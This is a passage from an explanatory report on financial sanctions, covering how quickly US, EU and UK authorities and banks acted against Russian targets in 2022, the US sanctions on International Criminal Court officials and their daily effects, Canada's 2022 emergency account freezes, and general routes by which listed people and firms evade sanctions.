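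Authorities that agreed on the targets still listed them on different days. The US listed VEB on 22 February and the EU on 23 February, but the UK listed it only on 28 February, together with Otkritie and Sovcombank. For six days, a London bank with a New York branch had to treat VEB as blocked at that branch but could lawfully deal with it in London. The UK published no wind-down licence when it listed the three banks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Sanctions tracker latest EU and UK sanctions imposed on Russia* (2022).

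The gap was wider for people. On 24 February, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told Parliament that the UK would target 100 individuals and entities, but OFSI's notice that day contained 11 new entries, five of them people. Igor Sechin, the head of the oil company Rosneft, had been on an American list since April 2014. The EU listed him on 28 February and the UK on 10 March, in the same round as Abramovich, according to the shipping insurer Steamship Mutual's *UK Russia Sanctions Update* (2022). The EU had listed 336 members of the Russian parliament by 23 February. The UK listed 386 people, including members of the Duma, the lower house, on 11 March, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Russia/Ukraine Crisis* (2022).

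These delays came before publication, so no bank could have shortened them. A person added to the EU's list can reasonably expect to be added to the British one soon, and may have ten days to rearrange British assets, which is longer than the delays inside most banks.

British law contributed to the delay. Before listing anyone, a minister had to decide that doing so was appropriate, and UK Finance blames this test for making the UK slower than its allies. The Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022 removed the test and created an urgent procedure. A minister can use it to list someone already listed by the US, the EU, Canada or Australia, and collect the evidence for a British case afterwards. According to *A Summary of New UK Sanctions Enforcement Powers* (2022), by the law firm Steptoe, the listing lapses after 56 days unless the minister certifies by then that it meets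 the usual British conditions.

The Act became law in the early hours of 15 March. That day the Foreign Secretary, Liz Truss, used it to list 361 individuals and eight entities, and listed four more people under the ordinary procedure, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary announces historic round of sanctions on Russia* (2022). Three of the four were the businessmen Mikhail Fridman, Petr Aven and German Khan. A further 12 individuals and two entities followed that evening. For names listed on 15 March, the 56 days ran out on 10 May.

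Britain froze the assets of 369 people less than a day after gaining a new legal power to do so, the fastest mass listing of the episode. Officials could move this quickly because they only had to check that an ally had already listed each person, instead of building each case themselves. WorldECR (2022), a trade publication on export controls and sanctions, reported that some British listings of 24 March relied on Canada's Russia regulations. A Canadian decision could thus become the legal ground for a British freeze, although the minister still had to choose to copy it. This extends the reach of whoever lists a name first.

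### The central bank and Swift

The allies announced the central bank and Swift measures on Saturday 26 February. The central bank measures took legal effect within two days, and the Swift measures within two weeks.

American officials wanted the central bank ban in force before American markets opened on Monday. In a call that began at 7:04 that morning, they told reporters that Russia had been trying since Saturday to bring its reserves home or move them to safer places, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on New Economic Restrictive Measures* (2022). The systems that settle large payments and securities mostly close at weekends, so the early announcement probably gave Russia less chance to move its reserves than it would have on a Wednesday. The Council of the European Union adopted and published its ban, *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334*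 (2022), on Monday, and it took effect the same day.

The UK was again slower. On Monday it said only that it intended to act (UK government, *UK Statement on Further Economic Sanctions*, 2022). Early on Tuesday it banned new loans to the Russian state and dealings in the state's newly issued securities, and it then passed another law against providing financial services to the central bank (law firm White & Case, *New UK sanctions target Russian Central Bank and Shipping*, 2022).

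Coordination was essential because Russia had moved many of its dollars out of the United States after it annexed Crimea in 2014. One official on the call claimed that nobody anywhere could now deal with the Russian central bank in dollars, but the order binds only "United States persons". It could make dollars held in Europe or Japan hard to use, since dollar payments generally need an American bank at some point, though Washington needed its allies to cut off the euros, yen and pounds.

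The effect was quick and very large. By Monday morning the rouble had lost more than 30% of its value, and the central bank had raised its interest rate from 9.5% to 20%. Screening software had almost nothing to do with this, because a few dozen institutions at most held the bulk of the reserves, and the officials had been warning American regulators of their plans since late 2021. This is good evidence that a few governments acting together can freeze a country's savings over a weekend, but we can learn little from it about how quickly thousands of institutions can find one person.

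Cutting banks off from Swift took longer because it needed several decisions, one after another. On 28 February the EU and the US were still settling the list of banks. American officials expected the EU to send the final list to Belgium, where Swift's board would vote on it. *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022), adopted on 1 March and published the next day, banned messaging services to seven banks from 12 March: VTB, Otkritie, Novikombank, Promsvyazbank, Bank Rossiya, Sovcombank and VEB. The ban also covers any Russian organisation more than 50% owned by one of them.

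Reuters' *EU excludes seven Russian banks from SWIFT* (2022) reported that the EU had given the banks ten days to wind down their use of SWIFT and had spared banks that handled energy payments. All seven were already under some form of EU or allied sanctions, so for many of their customers the ban cut off access that was already restricted. It had a greater effect on banks in countries that had imposed no sanctions, which could still deal lawfully with VTB, one of the seven, but lost the usual means of doing so.

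### How many names, and how much money

UK Finance tracked 803 listing updates in 2022, against 430 in 2020 and 270 in 2021. It also tracked 457 changes to laws and regulations in 2022, and it does not say whether the earlier totals include such changes. The dates it gives suggest fairly strongly that they do not. The 2022 count passed the 2021 total by mid-April, the 2020 total in early July and the two years' combined total of 700 in early November, which fits a year-end total of 803 better than one of 1,260.

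If the comparison is with 803, those dates fit a steady pace through the year, with 34% of the updates made by mid-April, 54% by early July and 87% by early November. If it is with 1,260 (803 plus 457), only 700 had been made by early November, and it is hard to believe that the other 560 came in the last eight weeks. So the comparable figures are 803, 430 and 270, and the number of listing updates roughly tripled in a year.

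Some updates must cover many names, however, since the UK listed 386 people on one day in March. The updates also weren't all about Russia, because authorities changed 19 of the 25 British sanctions regimes during the year.

Counting names gives a better idea of the pressure on banks. The EU's Russia list had 680 individuals and 53 entities on 28 February 2022, according to HSF Kramer. In Britain, UK Finance counted more than 1,200 individuals and over 160 entities under the Russia rules in February 2023. About 770 of these, more than half, reached banks on two working days, Friday 11 March and Tuesday 15 March 2022, assuming that ministers removed few names before the February count. By July 2026 the British total had grown to 3,450, including ships.

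In June 2022 a task force of the G7 countries, Australia and the European Commission reported that its members had frozen more than $30 billion belonging to listed Russian people and companies, and had immobilised about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. By March 2023 the amount frozen from listed people and companies had risen to more than $58 billion, but the immobilised reserves were still about five times as large.

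The amount of reserves immobilised is also often overstated. The $630 billion that American officials mentioned in February 2022 was Russia's total reserves, including gold and other assets that the allies could not immobilise. About €210 billion of the immobilised part is in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. In December 2025 the EU replaced six-monthly renewals of the immobilisation with an open-ended ban on returning the money.

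Nobody knows how much listed people had that could be frozen. A total of $58 billion could mean that banks found nearly everything within reach, or that they found little beyond accounts in the owners' own names.

### What the regulator found inside firms

The best evidence on how firms coped comes from *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023), a report by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms. The report covers over 90 firms, including high-street banks, investment banks, wealth managers, insurers and payment companies. Besides reviewing paperwork, the FCA used its own program, the Sanctions Screening Tool, which uses test data to measure how well a firm's system identifies listed people and companies.

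A test like this can help distinguish gaps in a bank's copy of the list from failures in name matching. Suppose a supervisor runs 1,000 listed names through a bank's system exactly as they appear on the list, then again with small spelling changes. If the first run raises 990 alerts, the ten missed names are probably absent from the bank's copy. If the second raises 850, the other 140 misses probably result from a threshold that is too high or a poor matching method.

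The FCA found that some firms' systems raised no alert for certain names on the official British list, and some of those firms could not give a good reason for leaving them out. Other systems matched spelling so strictly that minor variations let a listed person through. Some firms' settings were too loose, so already busy staff had to work through many false positives. Most of the firms did have software that could recognise variants of a name.

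Delays were just as common. Many firms had significant backlogs of alerts waiting for review, and some backlogs lasted a long time because the firm had too few staff. In many cases the firm blocked the account or payment when the alert appeared, before reviewing it, as Wise later chose to do.

The FCA also found that firms often set no deadline for loading a new version of the list, and some did not monitor how long it took. Several relied on an outside supplier without knowing when it updated its data, so they could not tell how long they took to block a newly listed name.

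Some large international groups ran their screening from a global centre that concentrated on American sanctions and paid too little attention to British ones. This mattered little for VTB, which both governments listed on the same day, but much more for someone on the British list alone.

The FCA published no detection rates and described its results with words such as "some" and "many", so a reader cannot tell whether five firms or 50 missed listed names. It chose firms partly because of specific intelligence about them, so the sample probably performed worse than the industry as a whole. It also did not break its results down by firm size.

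Even so, firms that had assessed their Russian exposure and planned for sanctions before February 2022 could apply the new rules faster. It is therefore quite believable that the large institutions that mattered most acted on the big bank listings "within hours". An American bank that runs a correspondent account for VTB has staff who deal with VTB, and they can block the account on the afternoon of the announcement without waiting for an overnight check.

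For an individual with an ordinary account, a more realistic estimate is that a well-run firm takes a day or so to cut off access, in line with the 17 hours Wise took to stop transfers in June 2022. There is no good reason to expect a cut-off within hours at a firm with no deadline for updating its list and a queue of unreviewed alerts. Smaller firms are probably more prone to these delays because they depend more on suppliers and have fewer specialists, but the published evidence doesn't prove it.

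### Companies that are not on the list

All of this concerns names that the authorities published. When OFAC listed VTB, it also named 20 subsidiaries, but it left banks to identify any other companies that its 50% rule covered.

The British test of control requires more judgement, because it can depend on whether one could reasonably expect a listed person to get their way in running the company. At the September 2022 talk, lawyers complained that the test was very hard to apply and that OFSI was inconsistent, giving a quick opinion on some companies and telling others to decide for themselves. Thomson answered that the Foreign Office would name companies directly where it could, but that the government could never provide a complete list. There are too many possible cases, ownership can change quickly, and the bank that deals with a company often knows more about it than OFSI does.

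OFSI also had too few staff for the work. It had about 45 before the invasion, and the volume of licence applications, reports and enquiries more than quadrupled almost immediately. OFSI issued some licences after staff had worked through the night. Other applications, especially those involving complicated ownership, waited in a backlog that it was still clearing that autumn.

The FCA found that some firms' customer records did not show the full ownership of the companies they served, so the firms could not show that they were screening everyone they should. Before a bank can cut off a company with a hidden owner, it has to discover the connection. That can take months or may never happen, particularly if the owner has already moved the shares to a relative or associate.

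## What does a listing do to one person's daily life?

The best-documented case is the US listing of prosecutors and judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which began in February 2025. The Court, based in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes when national courts are unable or unwilling to. It has 125 member states, but the US has never joined. The listed officials live in Europe and no European authority has listed them, so what they have lost there shows how much a foreign list can affect a person's life by itself.

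Most of the evidence is testimony from the listed people themselves, given to journalists, members of the European Parliament, campaign groups and an American court while they were trying to get the sanctions lifted. Few of the companies involved have given their side. But the accounts agree closely with one another and fit what one would expect from the law and the screening software.

### Who the US listed, and why

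In 2020 the first Trump administration put Fatou Bensouda, then prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, on the US sanctions list, and the Biden administration later removed her. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which declared a national emergency over any attempt by the Court to investigate, arrest or prosecute "protected persons". According to the complaint in *Prost v. Trump* (2026), a lawsuit by three of the Court's judges, these are Americans and the citizens or lawful residents of allies that have not accepted the Court's jurisdiction, such as Israel. An annex to the order named Karim Khan, the Court's prosecutor. The secretary of state can add other people after consulting the Treasury and the attorney general.

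| Date | Whom the US listed | Washington's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | Karim Khan (UK), prosecutor | Investigations of Americans and Israelis |
| 5 June 2025 | Judges Solomy Bossa (Uganda) and Luz Ibáñez Carranza (Peru) | Authorising the Afghanistan investigation |
| 5 June 2025 | Judges Reine Alapini-Gansou (Benin) and Beti Hohler (Slovenia) | Approving arrest warrants for two Israeli leaders |
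| 20 August 2025 | Judge Kimberly Prost (Canada) | Authorising the Afghanistan investigation |
| 20 August 2025 | Judge Nicolas Guillou (France) | Approving the Israeli warrants |
| 20 August 2025 | Deputy prosecutors Nazhat Shameem Khan (Fiji) and Mame Mandiaye Niang (Senegal) | Supporting the case against the Israeli leaders |
| 18 December 2025 | Judges Gocha Lordkipanidze (Georgia) and Erdenebalsuren Damdin (Mongolia) | Voting to reject an Israeli appeal |
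| 18 August 2026 | Tomoko Akane (Japan), the Court's president, and Abdoulaye Seye (Senegal), senior trial lawyer | Taking part in efforts to prosecute protected persons |
| 9 October 2026 | The Court itself | The same |

That makes 13 officials. Under the same order, the US also listed Francesca Albanese, the UN's expert on the Palestinian territories, and three Palestinian human rights groups. Together with the officials, they make up the 17 earlier listings that the State Department counted when it listed the Court, according to the specialist blog Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026).

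Washington argues that the Court has no legal authority over Americans or Israelis because neither country belongs to it. The Court's founding treaty also gives it power over crimes committed on the territory of a member state, whatever the suspect's nationality, and both Afghanistan and Palestine are members. The administration's aims have since widened. In the State Department's *Advancing the United States' Campaign to Address the Threat* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the Court "corrupt and fatally politicized". A month earlier, he had argued that it threatened Americans who carry out deportations or strikes on alleged drug boats, according to a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post's *US imposes sanctions on ICC President Tomoko Akane*. Reuters found that the sanctions were partly meant to head off future cases against Trump and his officials. Trump has said they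 were meant to defend the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and others.

The US listed Prost for a single vote in the Afghanistan appeal, more than five years after the panel ruled in March 2020. She had sat on the appeal for less than five months.

Bossa told the Coalition for the ICC, a group of campaigning organisations, that she believes she and Ibáñez Carranza were listed first because their countries carry little weight. Courthouse News' *Sanctioned for justice* describes the Coalition's report. Judges from Canada, Britain and Poland had joined the same ruling, but the British and Polish judges had left the Court by 2025, and the Canadian, Prost, was listed 11 weeks after Bossa. The order of the listings is therefore weaker evidence of discrimination than it first looks, though discrimination remains possible.

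### What stopped, and how soon

| Who | What stopped | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Hohler | Credit cards | Immediately |
| Hohler | Apple, iCloud, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts | Overnight, without warning |
| Hohler | Account at a European bank she had used for decades | Notice the day after the listing, closure within days |
| Prost | Credit cards | Immediately |
| Guillou | Hotel booking in France through Expedia | Hours after he made it |
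| Khan | Bank accounts and his Court email address | By May 2025, three months after the listing |

Hohler described her losses to members of the European Parliament in early 2026, according to Justice Info's article *Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty*. Prost told the Associated Press, for its article *Cut off by their banks and even iced out by Alexa*, that Amazon's voice assistant had also stopped answering her. Corlin reports Guillou's booking in the Euronews article *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge's daily life into a nightmare*.

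The cards stopped working faster than anything in the earlier timelines. Wise took five days to block a card in 2022 because it had to resolve an ambiguous match. Hohler and Prost are public figures with uncommon names, and their nationality and profession were in the news on the day of the listing, so a reviewer had very little to check.

The judges still draw salaries and come to work, and some of their cards remain usable for a while. Much of the disruption they describe is unpredictable. Hohler said that an insurer that covers her house today may end the contract tomorrow, and that she finds new obstacles every week. Shameem Khan told the Associated Press that when a card fails, she cannot be sure whether the cause is a glitch or the sanctions.

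### What American law required

The order blocks any property the officials have in the US, and any property of theirs that a US person holds anywhere. US persons include American companies and their foreign branches, and the order also forbids them to provide the officials with funds, goods or services. Violations can bring civil fines, and deliberate ones up to 20 years in prison. The sanctions blocked the accounts that two of the three judges who are suing had at American banks, according to *Kimberly Prost et al. v. Donald J. Trump et al.* from the Open Society Justice Initiative, whose lawyers represent Prost.

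For people who live in Europe, the ban on services matters much more than the freeze. Visa and Mastercard are American, so when a judge buys lunch in The Hague with a card from a Dutch bank, an American company usually has to process the payment. The bank can keep the judge as a customer and still be unable to supply a working card. Some countries have domestic card networks, such as France's Cartes Bancaires, but in 2025 the European Central Bank counted 13 of the 20 euro countries without one. Corlin reports that an online order from a European shop can also fail if the parcel travels with UPS, an American carrier.

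The ban also affected Americans who worked for the Court. One American lawyer in Khan's office had to stop investigating atrocities in Darfur because his boss was on the list, even though Washington supports the investigation. The Treasury gave the lawyer a licence after he sued.

Companies sometimes did more than the law required. Shortly after she was listed, Prost bought an e-book of a novel by the Hungarian writer Antal Szerb, and it later disappeared from her device. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts trade in books and other informational material, so the seller probably had no duty to remove it.

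OFAC also gave companies time to wind down their dealings with listed people. Its licence for the December 2025 listings allowed 30 days, as OFAC later confirmed in the official gazette, and Akane's listing in August 2026 came with a similar licence until 17 September. These licences allow companies to carry on for a month but do not require them to. When only one customer is at stake, ending the service on the first day is probably cheaper than paying a lawyer to work out what the licence covers.

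Khan's email is a disputed example. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his address. Microsoft has said that it never stopped serving the Court and was in contact with it throughout the process that ended with Khan's disconnection. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the Court decided to disconnect him. An American company could no longer lawfully provide him with the service without a licence.

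### What European banks did without being required to

The next day, Hohler's bank, which she has not named in public, told her that it would close her account. No European law required it to do so. She is an EU citizen, the Council of the EU has not listed her, and her government has publicly supported her.

Banks that turn away the sanctioned judges most likely do so because they fear US sanctions themselves. The order lets the secretary of state list any foreign person who provides goods or services to someone already listed, so a bank in Ljubljana or Amsterdam could in theory be added to the SDN list for serving its own customer. The risk must be small, because the US has not listed any bank for serving the judges. But a listed bank would lose its dollar accounts in New York, an enormous loss compared with the perhaps few hundred euros a year it earns from a single retail customer.

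Screening software also contributes, because many European banks check payments against the American and European lists in the same filter. The filter stops any payment that matches a listed name, regardless of which law applies. Hohler told the parliamentarians that banks sometimes reject her transfers even when both banks are European, the currency is the euro and nothing about the payment involves the US. Staff would have to justify releasing such a payment, but they can reject it without explanation.

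A listed person who finds a willing bank may still be unable to make or receive a payment, because the other party's bank, which the listed person doesn't choose, can decline it. Guillou said this had happened to some of his colleagues. The EU's ban on name checks during instant payments doesn't help, because it applies only to the EU's own freezes.

It is unknown how common over-compliance is, because nobody has published a count of the European banks that closed accounts or rejected payments for the officials, or of those that kept serving them. The testimony shows that it happens quickly and at banks with long-standing customers, but not that most banks do it.

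### Relatives and friends

The order bars the officials' immediate families from the US unless the secretary of state makes an exception, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International Criminal Court (ICC)*. Ibáñez Carranza told the Associated Press that her daughters can no longer attend conferences in the US for their work. Hohler mentioned children losing their visas and disruption to studies and jobs.

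Other effects had no basis in the order. Khan sent money to his ex-wife for their children, and a bank then froze her account. After a friend sent Hohler a Christmas present through Amazon, the company suspended the friend's accounts. Neither the friend nor the ex-wife was on any list. American law probably did require Amazon to refuse to deliver goods to a listed person, but it did not require the company to cut off the friend. An automatic check for suspicious links may confuse sending a listed judge a present with helping to evade the sanctions, and both Amazon and the bank seem to have acted before anyone investigated.

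Incidents like these can isolate a listed person further, because relatives and friends learn that sending money or parcels is risky.

### The listing of the Court

On 9 October 2026 the US added the International Criminal Court to the SDN list, with its street address and Dutch VAT number. OFAC also issued four general licences, which cover certain transactions with the Court, telecommunications and business software, pension payments, and certain detainees (*International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses*, 2026). The sanctions are due to take effect on 7 April 2027 (van den Berg, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, 2026). That gives the Court 180 days to prepare, whereas its judges lost their cards on the first day.

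Once the delay ends, companies that serve the Court will face the same threat as those that serve the judges. The Court has to receive its members' contributions and pay its staff and suppliers, and it also supports protected witnesses. The Dutch government has been looking for a way to keep the payments going, and Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen called the search "challenging", according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026).

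Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), a joint appeal with the International Federation for Human Rights, warned on 2 December that the Court could soon lose basic banking, partly because European banks go further than sanctions require. The two organisations want the Court to open an account at the European Central Bank, whose statute allows accounts for international organisations. They also propose that publicly owned banks with little American business serve the listed individuals. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the European Commission to use the EU's blocking statute, a law that can forbid European firms to obey certain foreign sanctions. The Commission has not yet done so.

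The experience of three Palestinian groups that the US listed in September 2025, Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, suggests what the Court could face. Courthouse News reports that Palestinian organisations under American sanctions lost bank accounts, websites and social media pages. They had difficulty paying salaries, donors withdrew, and staff with American nationality had to leave. The Court has far more powerful supporters, and 125 governments have a direct interest in keeping it solvent. But if it cannot pay its employees, the listing will affect hundreds of people who are not listed themselves.

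### Canada, February 2022

Canada froze residents' accounts in 2022 without publishing a list. Lorry drivers and others protesting against Covid-19 rules had occupied the streets around Parliament in Ottawa since late January and blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988, and an emergency order on finance took effect the next day.

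The order applied to anyone who took part in the banned protests, directly or indirectly. Banks, credit unions, insurers, crowdfunding sites and cryptocurrency exchanges had to keep checking whether they held property belonging to these people. If they did, they had to stop all dealings and report it to the federal police (RCMP) or the intelligence service. No court had to approve a freeze. The order protected institutions from civil lawsuits if they acted in good faith.

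The police gave banks the details of roughly 60 people and companies, mainly organisers and the owners or drivers of vehicles that had not left. Banks worked mostly from those names, but the order also required them to make their own judgments, and some froze accounts that the police had not mentioned. This gave them more discretion than they have with a sanctions list, where an official has already decided who is a target. Banks had legal protection if they froze an account by mistake and angered a customer, but they risked breaking an emergency law if they wrongly left one open.

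By 19 February, four days after the order took effect, institutions had frozen 76 accounts holding C$3.2 million. The total eventually reached about 280 accounts and C$8 million. Banks began to unfreeze accounts on 21 February, once police had cleared the streets, and the government revoked the emergency powers on 23 February. Most people had their money back within about a week of the freeze. While it lasted, the freeze was far more thorough than the restrictions the judges faced. It covered current accounts, credit cards and joint accounts, so a protester's spouse could lose access to the household's money. Protesters could not move to another Canadian bank because other banks had the same duty.

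Judge Paul Rouleau, who led the public inquiry into the emergency, reluctantly concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, but he criticised the lack of any procedure for people who wanted their accounts released. In January 2024 the Federal Court disagreed about the threshold, ruling that invoking the Act had been unreasonable and that the financial order had breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026, nearly four years after the last account reopened.

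### A journalist in Berlin, and Russia's domestic list

Unlike the judges, Hüseyin Doğru, a journalist in Berlin, lives under the authority that listed him. The Council of the EU listed him on 20 May 2025 under rules against Russian "destabilising activities". Its stated reason was that his media platform, red., had close ties to Russian state media and spread false information to divide a mainly German audience. Doğru denies working for Russia.

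The restrictions on Doğru are legal requirements rather than over-compliance by banks. Every bank in the Union must freeze his money, and the ban on making funds available to him rules out an ordinary salary as well as gifts of cash. National authorities can release frozen money for basic needs such as food, rent and medicine. According to German press reports, the Bundesbank allowed him €506 a month. Doğru has said that the authorities later blocked his wife's accounts too. Any bank in Germany that gave Doğru a normal account would be committing an offence, so he cannot get around a refusal by trying another bank, as the judges can.

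Russia's financial monitoring agency, Rosfinmonitoring, publishes a list of "terrorists and extremists" with well over 10,000 names, including Russian opposition politicians, anti-war activists and teenagers. The agency can list someone who has only been charged with a crime, so people can lose access to their accounts before any trial. Banks have to freeze a listed person's money within about a day. The law then generally lets people withdraw no more than 10,000 roubles (roughly €100) a month for themselves and the same amount for each dependant in the household.

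### Why some listings hurt more than others

The damage depends heavily on how a person pays for things. A Russian official who keeps his salary at a Russian bank and shops with a card from Russia's domestic Mir network will barely notice an American listing unless he travels or has assets abroad. Guillou pays by card and makes bookings online, as most people in Europe do, so he ran into the effects of his listing several times a week. He told reporters that at 50 he could still remember how to live as he had in the 1990s, but that for a 25-year-old who lives entirely online the same sanctions would be a "civil death".

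A listed person is more exposed when moving money between countries. A transfer from The Hague to Kampala is likely to pass through more banks than one within the Netherlands, and any of those banks may screen against the American list. Judges Bossa, Alapini-Gansou, Prost, Ibáñez Carranza and Akane all finish their nine-year terms in 2027, and some of the listed judges told the Coalition for the ICC that they did not know whether they could take their savings out of Europe.

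The state where a listed person lives affects them mainly through what its law orders banks to do. Government protests against listings have achieved much less. Slovenia defended Hohler publicly, and President Macron reportedly asked Trump to lift the sanctions on Guillou, yet both judges remained on the list and European banks went on refusing payments. Kai Ambos, a law professor at Göttingen, argues that France and Canada may be able to protect their judges to some extent while weaker countries cannot. That is plausible, since a government can press a bank privately, but Hohler's and Prost's experience suggests that the protection is slow and partial. The states where the judges live do allow them to hold bank accounts, which Doğru and the Ottawa protesters were not allowed to do.

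A person has fewer ways around sanctions when several authorities list them. Someone under American sanctions alone can look for a European bank with no dollar business, and someone under EU sanctions alone can move money that is already outside the EU to Dubai. Someone listed by the US, the EU and the UK has to rely on countries that apply none of their lists. But a single authority can do most of the damage, depending on which one it is. Russian courts have convicted several of the International Criminal Court's judges and prosecutors in their absence, and some of them face Russian arrest warrants. That makes travel to Russia and its allies dangerous, but none of the officials has reported losing a bank card as a result.

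## How do listed people and firms get around the cut-off?

Screening works when a listed person's money is held in their own name at an institution that obeys the list. To get around it, people can move the money before they are listed, put it under another name, keep it at a bank that the listing does not bind, or hold it in a form that needs no bank. Only some of these methods are crimes. A German bank's subsidiary in a country without sanctions, for example, may lend to clients its parent has to refuse, so not all the flows that economists measure are evasion in the legal sense.

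### Moving first

Listed people and firms can move money between the decision to list them and the moment their bank blocks their accounts. At MidFirst Bank, 98% of the money that passed through the listed customers' accounts did so on the first afternoon. People who expect to be listed may have weeks to move their money.

Roman Abramovich's seven children became the beneficiaries of trusts holding at least $4 billion for him in early February 2022, according to leaked files from a Cypriot corporate services firm that newspapers published in January 2023. The change came about three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and five weeks before Britain listed him. On 8 March 2022, Andrey Melnichenko's wife replaced him as beneficiary of the trust that held the fertiliser company EuroChem and the coal company SUEK, both of which he had built. The EU listed him the next day and his wife in June.

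Neither man was on a British or EU list on the day of the change, so neither broke a freeze, and the dates alone do not prove a motive. Authorities can respond by listing the relatives too, and in June 2023 the EU widened its Russia rules to cover close family members who benefit from leading businesspeople. But a trust can change its beneficiaries in a day, faster than 27 governments can decide on each added name.

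### Staying under half

A freeze on a person extends to the companies that person owns, and under OFAC's 50% rule this depends only on the size of the ownership stakes. If listed people together own at least half of a company, that company is also blocked, and its stakes in other companies count in full toward their 50% thresholds.

Suppose a listed man owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a shipyard. His economic share of the shipyard is only a quarter, but the rule blocks both companies. If he reduces his stake in the holding company to 49.9%, neither company is blocked any longer. A small sale can unblock a whole chain of companies in this way, provided no other listed person owns part of it.

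OFAC limits this. It tells banks to be careful with companies in which listed people hold large minority stakes, and it can always list a company by name. The sale has to be genuine and must not involve Americans. Property that an American institution blocked before the sale stays blocked until OFAC licenses its release, so selling down protects future business but not money already frozen.

British and EU rules also take into account who controls the company, and the European Commission's guidance, unlike OFSI's, is to add up the stakes of several listed owners. US, British and EU authorities can therefore treat the same company differently.

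| Who owns the company | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| One listed man with 60% | Blocked | Frozen | Frozen |
| Two listed men with 30% each, acting independently | Blocked | Frozen | Not frozen |
| One listed man with 49% who still chooses the directors | Not blocked automatically | Frozen | Frozen |

The control test is harder to escape on paper, but a bank can seldom see who gives the directors their orders.

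An owner can also reduce their stake with OFAC's agreement. In April 2018 the US listed the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska together with EN+ and Rusal, the companies through which he controlled much of the world's aluminium supply outside China. Aluminium prices jumped and European governments complained. OFAC repeatedly extended the wind-down period, and in January 2019 it removed the companies, but not Deripaska, after he had cut his stake in EN+ from about 70% to under 45% and given up control. It is hard to measure how often owners reduce their stakes without asking OFAC, because a successful transfer looks like an ordinary sale.

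### A spelling that the software missed

A spelling variant can defeat screening without any effort by the customer, as happened in the Bank of Scotland case, where the listed man used his genuine passport. OFSI did not name him, but Greenberg Traurig's *UK's OFSI Imposes £160,000 Penalty on Bank of Scotland* identifies him as Dmitrii Ovsyannikov, a former governor of Sevastopol in Russian-occupied Crimea.

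According to OFSI, four of the 24 payments brought £76,000 into the account, all from another account at the same bank, and the other 20 took out £1,383.39. If those were the only movements, about £74,600 was still there when the bank restricted the account on 24 February 2023. The variant gave him a working current account for two and a half weeks, but he spent little of the money. OFSI still treated the whole £76,000 as funds made available to him and considered that he had successfully circumvented the sanctions.

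The bank found him through an internal investigation of a related account, not through better name matching. Four days earlier, a reviewer had learned that he had been under sanctions, but the bank then had no explicit instruction for such reviewers to pass every possible sanctions link to the sanctions team. OFSI halved the bank's £320,000 penalty because it had reported the breach promptly and voluntarily. OFSI expects banks with more exposure to buy or build richer lists, which would make this route harder to use. It is a poor way to hide large sums for long, since one news search was enough to expose it.

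### Banks that the listing does not bind

*Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2023) found that banks in Germany cut lending to countries under EU and UN financial sanctions by about 37%, while their affiliates abroad often increased it. The study used regulatory data on German banks from 2002 to 2015.

*Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses*, the 2018 working paper of the same study, covers 11 sanctions episodes. It compares the change in lending to sanctioned countries with the change elsewhere over the same period, so that a general credit boom or slump does not distort the result. That version put the fall at 38%. It found no change at the average foreign affiliate and a relative increase only at affiliates in countries with low financial standards. The published version finds increases more widely, both at affiliates in countries that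 had not adopted the sanctions and at affiliates in countries that had adopted them but had weak institutions and weak policies against crime.

EU sanctions bind any company incorporated in a member state, including its foreign branches, although the Bundesbank has interpreted asset freezes more narrowly. The sanctions do not bind subsidiaries incorporated abroad, so some of the extra lending was probably lawful. Because the study measures lending to whole countries, where most borrowers were never listed, part of the 37% must be over-compliance, and part of the increase abroad must be ordinary business with unlisted clients. The data end before 2022, when sanctions on Russia made banks far more nervous.

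Payments show a similar pattern. In *You're Banned! The Effect of Sanctions on German Cross-Border Financial Flows*, Besedes, Goldbach and Nitsch examined monthly German balance-of-payments data from 2005 to 2014, when Germany imposed financial sanctions on 20 countries. Direct flows between Germany and a sanctioned country fell immediately in both directions. But when the EU had acted without the UN, flows between Germany and the sanctioned country's main trading partners rose, which the researchers interpreted as evasion through third countries.

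The pattern may also have a more innocent explanation. In *Cheap talk?* (2021), the same three economists found that German companies hit by sanctions expanded their business in other countries, some of them close trading partners of the target. A manufacturer that loses its Iranian customers and finds new ones in Dubai produces the same trade figures as one that ships to Iran through Dubai. The companies that expanded elsewhere tended to be unusually large, and the economists found no effect on their employment or total sales.

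Russia has tried to reduce its need for Western banks. Its officials say that it settles more than 90% of its trade with China in roubles and yuan, which keeps the payments away from New York. But the Chinese banks involved still need their own dollar accounts, so the threat of losing them remains. Russia's Mir card network had the same problem. In September 2022 OFAC warned foreign banks about new agreements with Mir's operator, and within days two large Turkish banks, Isbank and DenizBank, stopped accepting Mir cards. According to *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia's War Machine*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, even banks in friendly countries have grown more sensitive to this threat, and crypto-assets and informal brokers have filled part of the gap.

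### Bags of cash

Promsvyazbank, the listed state bank that finances Russia's defence industry, launched A7, the largest of the new intermediaries, in October 2024. The Centre for Information Resilience's *A7 Abroad* (2025) concludes that A7 was a tool for sanctions evasion from the start. Promsvyazbank owns 49% of A7, and Ilan Shor, a businessman convicted of fraud in Moldova, owns the rest.

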